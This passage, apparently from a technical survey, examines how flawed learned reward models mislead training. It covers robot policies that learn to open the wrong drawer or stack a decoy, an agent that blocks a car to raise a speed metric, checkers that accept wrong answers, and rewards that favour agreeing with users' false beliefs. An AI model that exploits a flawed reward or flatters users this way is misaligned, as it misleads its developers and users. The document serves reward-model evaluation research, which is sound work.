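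The researchers measured only accuracy, so the experiment shows that the reward models rely on a known feature but not how optimisation would affect a policy's use of it. Training a policy on each reward model and counting how often the policy starts a reply with the planted phrase would connect the feature to the failure directly.

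## Confused rewards that the comparison does not catch

Optimising a policy against a confused reward can raise true reward while making one particular kind of failure more common. Researchers can miss these cases because they usually start looking for a spurious feature only after an inversion has shown that the learned reward is wrong. The clearest measured case is in *CriticHack*, which trained robot policies on rewards computed from camera images.

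### The robot opens the wrong drawer more often

The main learned reward in these experiments was Robometer, a vision-language model. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Robometer*, 2026) trained it on comparisons and progress labels from more than a million recordings of robots and people. It takes an instruction and eight frames of an episode, and returns the probability that the robot has completed the task.

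The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An episode succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. Both measurements came from the simulator, so the learned reward did not affect them.

The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers fine-tuned it with PPO against the frozen Robometer. As a control, they fine-tuned the starting policy with the same settings on the simulator's completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer has opened. They tested every policy on the same 512 episodes.

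| Reward used for training | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer's average score rose by 0.137 in the first row, so someone comparing the policy before and after training would see predicted reward and success rise together. In the control, the same optimiser raised success without making the policy open the wrong drawer much more often. The two groups of runs differed only in the reward, and the difference in wrong-object failures between them was 9.2 ± 3.8 points.

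The second reward model comes from *RoboReward* (2026), which warns that scoring failures too highly can reinforce the wrong behaviour. Liang and colleagues had already reported that RoboReward gives high scores to robots that handle the wrong object. The drawer results show that Robometer has the same fault, which a rising success rate can hide.

The success rate also includes episodes in which the robot opened both drawers. With three repeat runs added for each reward, training with Robometer raised success by 10.0 points, but about half of that gain came from these episodes. Successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 points when training with the completion signal.

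The fault also appeared on a physical robot arm with a matching cabinet, where the researchers ran the policies for 120 trials per condition without further training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2% and the control policies in 10.0%. The success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal.

### Why the reward looks accurate

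The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for successes against all failures, but only 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures.

The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, in which the robot usually made little progress. Robometer separated successes from these other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, so the total is

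$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. The starting policy is weak and produces many easy failures, which dominate the average.

To find out what Robometer had missed, the researchers kept the frames and changed only the instruction. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, average scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02, so Robometer distinguishes between kinds of task. But it does not reliably match the instruction to the right drawer. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave a higher average score to episodes where the robot had opened the middle drawer (0.75) than to failures where the robot had opened the top one (0.60).

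Robometer was trained partly on videos paired with the wrong instruction, and it correctly ordered 97.6% of unseen pairs from different tasks. A model may pass that test by recognising the action or the type of object. *CriticHack* therefore recommends adding harder training examples, in which the robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene.

### A check before training

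Under the exponential tilt, weak optimisation makes outcomes more common if they score above the starting policy's average. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 across all episodes. Weak optimisation should therefore make both successes and wrong-object failures more common, and low-scoring failures less common, even though successes score highest.

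In five Robometer runs from a second starting policy, 302 episodes that had been failures other than wrong-object failures became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Nearly equal numbers of episodes switched each way between success and wrong-object failure, 45 in one direction and 50 in the other.

A researcher can use the rule before training by running the starting policy once, labelling each episode by outcome and scoring it with the learned reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they compete with, training will probably make them more common. This check took between 120 and 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

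A wrong-object failure competes with different episodes in each task. In the drawer task, it can replace any other episode, so it is compared with the average of all episodes. In the second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Episodes where the robot stacked the decoy are therefore compared with successes.

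The table gives the result of each of nine studies. The last column shows the share of wrong-object failures before and after training on the learned reward.

| Task and starting condition | Reward | Mean score, wrong-object failures | Mean score, competing episodes | Predicted to increase? | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
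| Drawer, first policy | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, first policy | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in favoured position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in favoured position | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
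| Stacking, near-red and blue decoys | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in favoured position | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions held, in that wrong-object failures rose more than under the true reward only where the check had predicted it. The researchers made seven of the predictions before training, all except the two for Robometer on the drawer task.

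The stacking results arose because Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. When the decoy was there, training raised the rate of decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the cubes, the same bias favoured the correct cube, and success reached 88%. A reward can therefore pass or fail the test on the same task depending on where the objects are.

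The check works only with the right comparison. If the researchers had compared wrong-object failures with all episodes in the stacking task, they would have predicted more of these failures in two placements where they disappeared. If they had compared them with successes in the drawer task, they would have missed the increase under Robometer from the first policy, where successes scored slightly higher than the failures. The check therefore requires knowing which behaviours the policy is likely to exchange for one another. The nine studies are also closely related, since four use the same drawer layout and starting policy.

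Shapira and colleagues ran a similar check on language models. For each question in which the user stated a false belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, so an average over all questions could have hidden the increase.

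### Putting the other objects back

The researchers repaired Robometer's reward without retraining it. After each simulated episode, they moved every object not named in the instruction back to its original position, rendered the eight frames again and scored the new frames instead. They did not change the positions of the robot or the named object. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed a closed middle drawer and an upper drawer that had not moved, so the episode scored low.

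On the drawer task, training on this re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, close to the results of training with the completion signal. In the stacking placement where Robometer had favoured the decoy, success rose from 19% to 82% and decoy stacks fell to zero. On the physical robot, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

Two controls show that the improvement came from putting the objects back. When the researchers rendered the frames again without moving anything, wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks. When they instead set the reward to zero if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, success on the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 of 512 episodes. Most of the successful episodes nudged another drawer slightly, so this rule removed their reward too.

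The repair needs a simulator that can restore objects to their earlier positions, but no outcome labels. It also hides side effects on those objects from the learned reward, so the reward cannot penalise a robot for knocking them over. If a task requires moving an unnamed obstacle, putting the obstacle back could make a correct episode look impossible.

### Stopping before true reward falls

A test can also miss a fault because the optimiser is too weak to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed, hand-written rewards. True reward fell as the agents became more capable under five of the rewards, and in four of these the drop was sudden.

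In one task, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the agent was trained to maximise the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the more numerous cars on the motorway could drive faster, but it made the stopped car's journey much longer. A test that used only a small network would not have revealed the problem with this reward.

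The comparison can miss a confused reward if training stops too early. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes runs in which true reward rises with the flawed reward and then suddenly collapses, so a researcher who stops before the collapse sees no warning in either curve.

How early the fall comes can depend on the starting policy. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied a reward of 1 for every answer that an automatic checker accepts, including some wrong ones. If the checker accepts a share $p$ of answers and a share $q$ of those are wrong, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. Writing a dot for the rate of change during training, this share falls only when

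$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p.$$

Suppose training raises $p$ from 40% to 80% and $q$ from 10% to 30%. Correct answers rise from 36% to 56%, and accepted errors rise from 4% to 24%. If training continues until $p$ is 90% and $q$ is 50%, correct answers fall to 45%.

In the small simulated decision problem, how correctness changed during training depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. Correctness rose throughout the recorded training when 10% were wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell from the beginning when 50% were.

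Overrating a bad behaviour can also slow training, even if the policy does not end up settling on that behaviour. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that this can happen when a bad output scores above the policy's average but below the best output. The policy may stay near the bad output for a long time, so true reward rises slowly and predicted reward stays below the reference policy's. A researcher would probably conclude that the optimiser had failed. Training looks the same when a reward gives nearly equal scores to everything.

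### Correlates that cost nothing

More optimisation does not expose the confusion if the policy can pursue a correlate without losing true reward, as in the harmless version of the two-feature example. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's models, beginning with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. No drop in an evaluation or jump in a training metric pointed to the problem.

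OpenAI traced the habit partly to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI compared answers to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and the reward tended to favour answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

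The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI suggests that later training reused answers containing the words and reinforced the habit. A correlate that is harmless in the setting where a researcher tests the reward can therefore appear in other settings, where it may be unwelcome. Staff and users noticed the mentions of creatures, and OpenAI confirmed the increase by counting the words. OpenAI might never have found the increase from a score for the overall quality of answers.

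### Stronger optimisation, a control or a finer measure?

Stronger optimisation would expose some of these faults. In another *CriticHack* experiment, the policy stayed fixed and training only selected which of 24 noise patterns to feed it. Two runs with the algorithm GRPO concentrated on the patterns with the highest Robometer scores. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 of 64 episodes and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In the other, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53. An ordinary comparison of predicted and true reward would catch this decline.

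However, when the learned reward scores success highest, as in one version of the feeding example, stronger optimisation can remove a fault that a moderately trained policy would have. The researcher should therefore test at the optimisation strength developers plan to use, as well as at higher strengths. Stopping earlier does not solve the problem either, since wrong-object failures in the Robometer runs from the second starting policy had already risen by 0.7 points at the first checkpoint and rose further at each later one.

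A control trained on the true reward is more useful, and with enough runs it revealed the drawer fault. Across eight runs per reward, there was an inversion: the Robometer policies scored 0.056 higher than the control policies under Robometer, but their success rate was 4.5 points lower. With only five runs per reward, the uncertainty range for the difference in success rate reached zero. When training started from the second policy, the Robometer policies' success rate was 4.9 points lower, but the two groups scored almost the same under Robometer, so there was no clear inversion. A gap of this size also does not indicate that the robot is opening the wrong drawer.

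The best remedy is to count each type of failure separately and compare the counts with the control's. The success rate treats opening the wrong drawer as no worse than doing nothing, which may not be what the user wants. Suppose a success is worth 1, a wrong-object failure −1 and any other failure 0. When the same policies are scored this way, the apparent improvement from Robometer training disappears. Robometer training lowers the average by 0.7 points per 100 episodes, while training on the completion signal raises it by 12.3.

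These counts need information from outside the training process. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the prompts, answers and checker's decisions can show whether some accepted answers are wrong, because the records would be identical if all of them were right. They trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. The checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct training, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

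Someone must still decide which types of failure to count. The researchers knew to look for the wrong drawer, but few people would have thought to count goblins. Reviewing the highest-scoring episodes can suggest other types to count. In the study of the second starting policy, 13 of the 16 episodes that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures, which a person watching the videos would soon notice.

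The evidence for the check before training is also narrow. It comes from two simulated tasks, with outcome categories that the researchers defined in advance, and they tested only the drawer task on a physical robot. The starting policies were weak, and their many low-scoring failures pulled the average score down. If the first drawer policy had succeeded in 80% of episodes, with the same average score for each outcome, the overall average would have been about 0.61, the same as for wrong-object failures. The check would then have predicted almost no increase in those failures, so researchers should repeat it whenever the starting policy changes.

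## Whether cheaper checks can replace the full test

On the drawer task, scoring a few hundred episodes from the starting policy predicted a failure that would otherwise have taken a full training run to find. Researchers have proposed other measurements that avoid training a policy, and most don't require anyone to name the possible failures in advance. Some measure the distance between the learned reward and the true one, and others measure how often the learned reward gives the best of several replies the highest score. To judge such a measurement, a researcher can apply it to a range of learned rewards, train a policy on each, and see how well the measurement predicted the policies' true reward.

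### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues devised the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to compare two rewards without training a policy. The comparison is difficult because two rewards can differ at every step and still lead to the same best policy. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The function $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Over a long trajectory, the added terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, which the policy does not control. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a comparison must ignore shaping to treat equivalent rewards as equivalent.

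The researcher first collects a set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. For each reward $R$, they calculate $m(s)$, its average over moves from state $s$ with a random action and a random next state, and $\bar m$, the average of $m$ over random states. They then convert the reward to a standard form:

$$\tilde R(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m.$$

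The terms added to $R$ cancel any shaping. Finally, the researcher calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over the collected transitions. The EPIC distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

A distance of 0 means a perfect correlation, 0.71 means no correlation, and 1 means that the rewards are exact opposites.

Suppose an agent moves between two states, X and Y, and gets a true reward of 1 whenever it ends a step in Y. A learned reward equals the true reward plus shaping, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Phi(X) = 0$ and $\Phi(Y) = 10$.

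| Move | True reward | Learned reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The learned reward averages 5 over moves from X, −5 over moves from Y and 0 overall. Its standard form for the move from X to Y is therefore $10 + 0.9 \times (-5) - 5 - 0 = 0.5$. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.71 and a distance of 0.38 before conversion, and the distance falls to 0 afterwards.

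EPIC can reveal differences that the optimisation test misses. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. The rewards have different best policies only if the agent sometimes slips, so training policies on the grid without slipping would show no difference. EPIC does distinguish the rewards, with a distance of 0.27 between them.

In a maze task, EPIC distances from the true reward predicted how well policies trained on learned rewards would do. When the distances were computed on transitions from a random policy, a reward fitted to preferences had a distance of 0.07, and the policy trained on it earned −5.6, close to the −5.2 earned with the true reward. Two rewards from an inverse reinforcement learning method had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and led to returns of −27 and −31. The policies trained alongside those two rewards had done well, so testing only those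 policies would not have revealed the problem. EPIC was also fast on a simpler task, where a full set of comparisons took less than two hours and a rougher calculation took 17 seconds.

The measured distance depends on which transitions the researcher collects. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. A random policy rarely reaches that spot. Measured on that policy's transitions, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than any of the learned rewards, but the policy trained on it earned −30. When they mixed random and expert behaviour, the distance rose to 0.397.

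Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage that a reward with a small distance can do. Let $K$ be a number such that no transition is more than $K$ times as common under either reward's best policy as in the collected data. The true return lost by following the learned reward's best policy is then at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2\,D}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\|R\|_2$ measures the typical size of the true reward. In the earlier example of a feeding robot, the spoon is behind the patient's head in 1% of the data and 50% of the time under the optimised policy, so $K$ is at least 50. If the true reward at each step is either 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than $2/(1-\gamma)$ anyway, and the theorem adds information only for distances below 0.0025. If the data contain no behind-the-head states at all, no finite $K$ exists and the theorem gives no limit.

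### Close on the training data, far on the policy's data

Tien and colleagues measured EPIC distances between learned and true rewards on both the reward's training data and the data from policy training.

| Learned reward | Distance on the reward's training data | Distance on the policy's data |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, random judge | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
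| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Feeding, food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The reward fitted to the random judge's labels was closer to the true reward on the training data than the reward fitted to perfect labels, but farther from it on the policy's data. A researcher who compared the two rewards only on the training data would have chosen the one that led to the worse policy.

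This reversal is small. The distances, which Tien and colleagues averaged over three seeds without reporting the spread, correspond to correlations between 0.95 and 0.97. The comparison of network sizes is more striking, because the larger network's correlation with the true reward fell from 0.91 on the training data to about zero on the policy's data, while the smaller network's fell from 0.89 to 0.28.

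EPIC did detect the problem when the network could not observe the food. On the training data, the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was only 0.06, compared with 0.95 when the food was visible. Because the fault already affected behaviour in the training data, the researchers could have found it without optimising a policy.

Measuring the distance on the optimised policy's data would catch more faults, but the researcher would have to train that policy first, and could then measure its true reward directly. Gleave and colleagues instead recommend using a broad mixture of expert and random behaviour, which worked for Mirage, but Tien and colleagues' training data already mixed expert and random actions. Random actions add variety, but they seldom produce a long, coordinated movement such as spinning an arm at high speed.

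### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC has another weakness with learned rewards. Its averages pair each state with randomly drawn next states, so they include the reward's scores for moves that no agent could make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The training data contains nothing similar, so a learned reward's score for that move is arbitrary.

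The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) is an alternative to EPIC that uses a model of the environment to draw next states that can follow from the current one. The rest of the calculation is almost the same. DARD was tested on a modified version of Reacher, in an experiment repeated five times. A policy trained on a reward fitted to numerical scores earned 82.3, about the same as the 82.4 earned with the true reward, while a policy trained on a reward fitted to preferences earned only 32.8. With transitions from random behaviour, EPIC wrongly gave the preference reward a smaller distance from the true reward, 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the reward fitted to scores. DARD correctly gave it a larger distance, 0.064 compared with 0.050.

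DARD works poorly when all the moves available from a state earn almost the same reward, because noise in the learned reward can then dominate the result. Such states are common for robots with short time steps and a reward that changes smoothly with distance. DARD also samples only about one step beyond the collected transitions, but a robot arm needs many steps to reach an unusual speed. Tien and colleagues suggested trying DARD on misidentified rewards but did not do so.

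*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses a score called TAC, which compares how the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories. The paper argues that TAC is more informative than a policy's performance because it covers all the trajectories, not only the highest-ranked ones. That makes it reasonable for checking whether a reward expresses the right preferences overall. But optimising a policy favours the highest-scoring behaviour, so an error at the top of the ranking affects the resulting policy far more than an error in the middle.

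### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

EPIC, DARD and TAC require a true reward or a substitute for it. Language model developers more often use benchmarks, which measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of labelled replies.

Wen and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts the result of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as a stand-in for the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated the ratio of gains described earlier, which is better when higher, although they call it the normalised drop ratio.

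The rank correlations reported earlier, 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, are between accuracy and this ratio. Rewards with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. With PPO, the policy trained on the most accurate reward had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, about the same as if it had ranked second every time.

These correlations are less precise than they look, because the 90 pairs come from only ten models. In a separate comparison of KL penalties, the correlation for PPO was 0.484 without a penalty and highest, at 0.669, with a moderate one. This fits the idea that accuracy is a better guide when the policy stays close to its starting point.

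Flipped labels also produce rewards that range from good to poor, which makes them easier to rank. Wen and colleagues found a much weaker relationship among rewards trained on different amounts of data, possibly because those rewards were so similar. A developer choosing between several well-made rewards has much the same problem of comparing similar rewards. Labelling five replies per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO slightly, from 0.642 to 0.671.

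In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model, each with a different public reward model. They then collected 12,190 votes on the copies from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two anonymous models. The best predictor of the copies' ratings was the reward models' accuracy on an earlier set of Arena votes, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the ratings. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated copy.

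With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 is also the best result from many measures, so it is probably somewhat too high. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

The training method also made the prediction easier. Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on a fixed set of better and worse replies. Each reward model picked these from 16 replies per prompt that the language model had written before training. The reward model therefore never scored replies that the language model learned to write later, which gave the language model much less opportunity to find the reward model's errors than PPO would have.

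Newer benchmarks are harder, but their scores still don't fully predict how a policy will perform. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the reward model usually has to pick the one correct reply out of four, and leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. One category uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, to test whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. This can expose a reward in which an irrelevant preference outweighs correctness. Scores on the benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-n results. For PPO, Malik and colleagues found them helpful but not sufficient, because performance could drop significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different language-model lineages.

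Several studies from 2026 found weaker relationships. For *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the gain in a stand-in reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and two other benchmarks had lower correlations.

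*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a reply. On one benchmark, the trained policies' performance had a correlation of 0.366 with the accuracy of the reward models' choices, and 0.947 with a score that also took account of the reasons. According to the paper, this is because a reward model can choose correctly by relying on a spurious correlate. But the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, so they could hardly have distinguished the models. Checking the reasons is a promising way to look for causal confusion, but an ordinary reward model outputs only a number, and the reasons a model writes may not have determined its choice.

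### Counting only the errors that matter

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes a harm-aware accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to affect training. It does not penalise a wrong ranking if the worse reply still scores below the policy's average, because training rarely makes such a reply more common, by the same rule as in the check on the starting policy's episodes. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, although its correlations also stayed below 0.4. It requires sampling replies from the policy, which takes little compute compared with training.

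The same paper proves that errors on replies that are rare under the starting policy hardly affect training, but only for a limited time. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error on these replies, $T$ the training time and $\epsilon$ the permitted change in the policy. In a simple version of the model, the proof requires the replies' total starting probability to be at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10T}}.$$

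Each additional unit of training time makes this limit about 22,000 times smaller, so an error that is safe to ignore in a short run may matter in a longer one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real training may tolerate more than the limit allows. The condition is still consistent with the earlier calculation, in which an overrated reply with a starting share of 0.01% came to dominate the optimised policy.

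### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A learned reward can rank replies correctly and still produce a weak policy if it scores all the policy's replies almost the same. Razin and colleagues showed in 2025 that low variance in the reward slows training, a result that *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* discusses.

In the simplest model, the policy has one adjustable number for each reply, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the reply more likely. Gradient training changes the logit of reply $y$ at the rate $\pi(y)\,(\hat r(y) - \hat V)$, where $\hat V$ is the policy's current average predicted reward. That average then rises at the rate

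$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(\hat r(y) - \hat V)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,(\hat r(y) - \hat V)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_\pi(\hat r).$$

The inequality holds because no probability exceeds 1. Predicted reward therefore cannot rise faster than the variance of the scores across the policy's replies.

Suppose a policy writes a good reply half the time and a bad one half the time. One learned reward scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the replies with 100% accuracy, but under the second reward the policy's logits and the true reward initially change 50 times more slowly.

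Multiplying the second reward's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. The problem is harder to solve if a reward's scores are widely spread on a benchmark's replies but fall within a narrow part of that range on the policy's own replies. Rescaling the reward to a standard spread on the benchmark would then still leave the policy's replies with nearly equal scores. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward that trains one language model quickly may train another slowly, and a benchmark that gives each reward a single score cannot show this difference.

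In the optimisation test, low variance in the learned reward across replies to the same prompt usually looks like a failed optimiser, because the reference policy has a higher predicted reward than the optimised policy. A researcher who looked only at true reward could mistake this for causal confusion. Measuring the variance takes only a few replies per prompt from the starting policy and no labels. But high variance is not evidence that the reward is sound, because a confused reward with widely spread scores can quickly teach the wrong behaviour.

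### Screening before optimisation

The checks differ in cost, in what the researcher needs to know, and in how much they predict.

| Check | Main cost | What the researcher needs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Scoring a fixed set of replies or trajectories | Preference labels | Best-of-n results fairly well in some studies, PPO results less reliably |
| EPIC | Seconds to hours on small simulated tasks | True reward and recorded transitions | Policies whose behaviour resembles the recordings |
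| DARD | As for EPIC, plus a model of the environment | True reward, transitions and the model | The order of learned rewards in two simulated tasks |
| Harm-aware accuracy | Sampling from the starting policy | Preference labels and the starting policy | Usually a little more than accuracy |
| Reward variance | Sampling from the starting policy | The starting policy | Speed of learning, but not its direction |
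| Best-of-n | Generating and scoring many replies | True or stand-in reward | Errors that the starting policy already produces |
| Optimisation test | At least one training run per reward | True or stand-in reward | Failure at the strengths tested |

Checks that skip policy training are most useful for rejecting a reward. If held-out accuracy is low, or the EPIC distance is near 0.7 on ordinary data, the reward fails even on familiar behaviour, and training a policy would add little. A good result does not show that a reward is sound. With the largest datasets, all four rewards that failed Tien and colleagues' test had held-out accuracies above 92%.

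Accuracy can also narrow a long list of candidates. A developer with twenty reward models could discard the clearly less accurate ones, measure the variance of the rest on the intended policy, and run the optimisation test on the few that remain. The developer shouldn't use accuracy to choose between models that are only two or three points apart.

Best-of-n is a useful intermediate step because it optimises against the reward without training a policy. Frick and colleagues generated 32 replies to each of a set of questions with checkable answers, then recorded how often the reply chosen by the reward model was correct as the number of candidates grew. On programming problems, many reward models chose worse replies when given more candidates. Every reward model being tested can score the same replies, which saves computation, but a larger $n$ soon requires a lot of it. Wen and colleagues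 used 1,280 replies per prompt, which required about 35 million samples and scores.

If developers will use the reward only to choose among a few replies from an existing model, a simpler check may be enough. They can label a sample of those replies and measure the reward's accuracy on the kind of choice they will use it for.

The full test is necessary when training can produce behaviour that nobody has recorded, such as a new movement or a new style of reply. The researcher can't sample that behaviour in advance because the optimiser has not yet found it. The test is also necessary when developers plan to optimise an existing reward harder than before. Bakshi and Bose's drawer reward, for example, worked under gentle search but failed under strong search.
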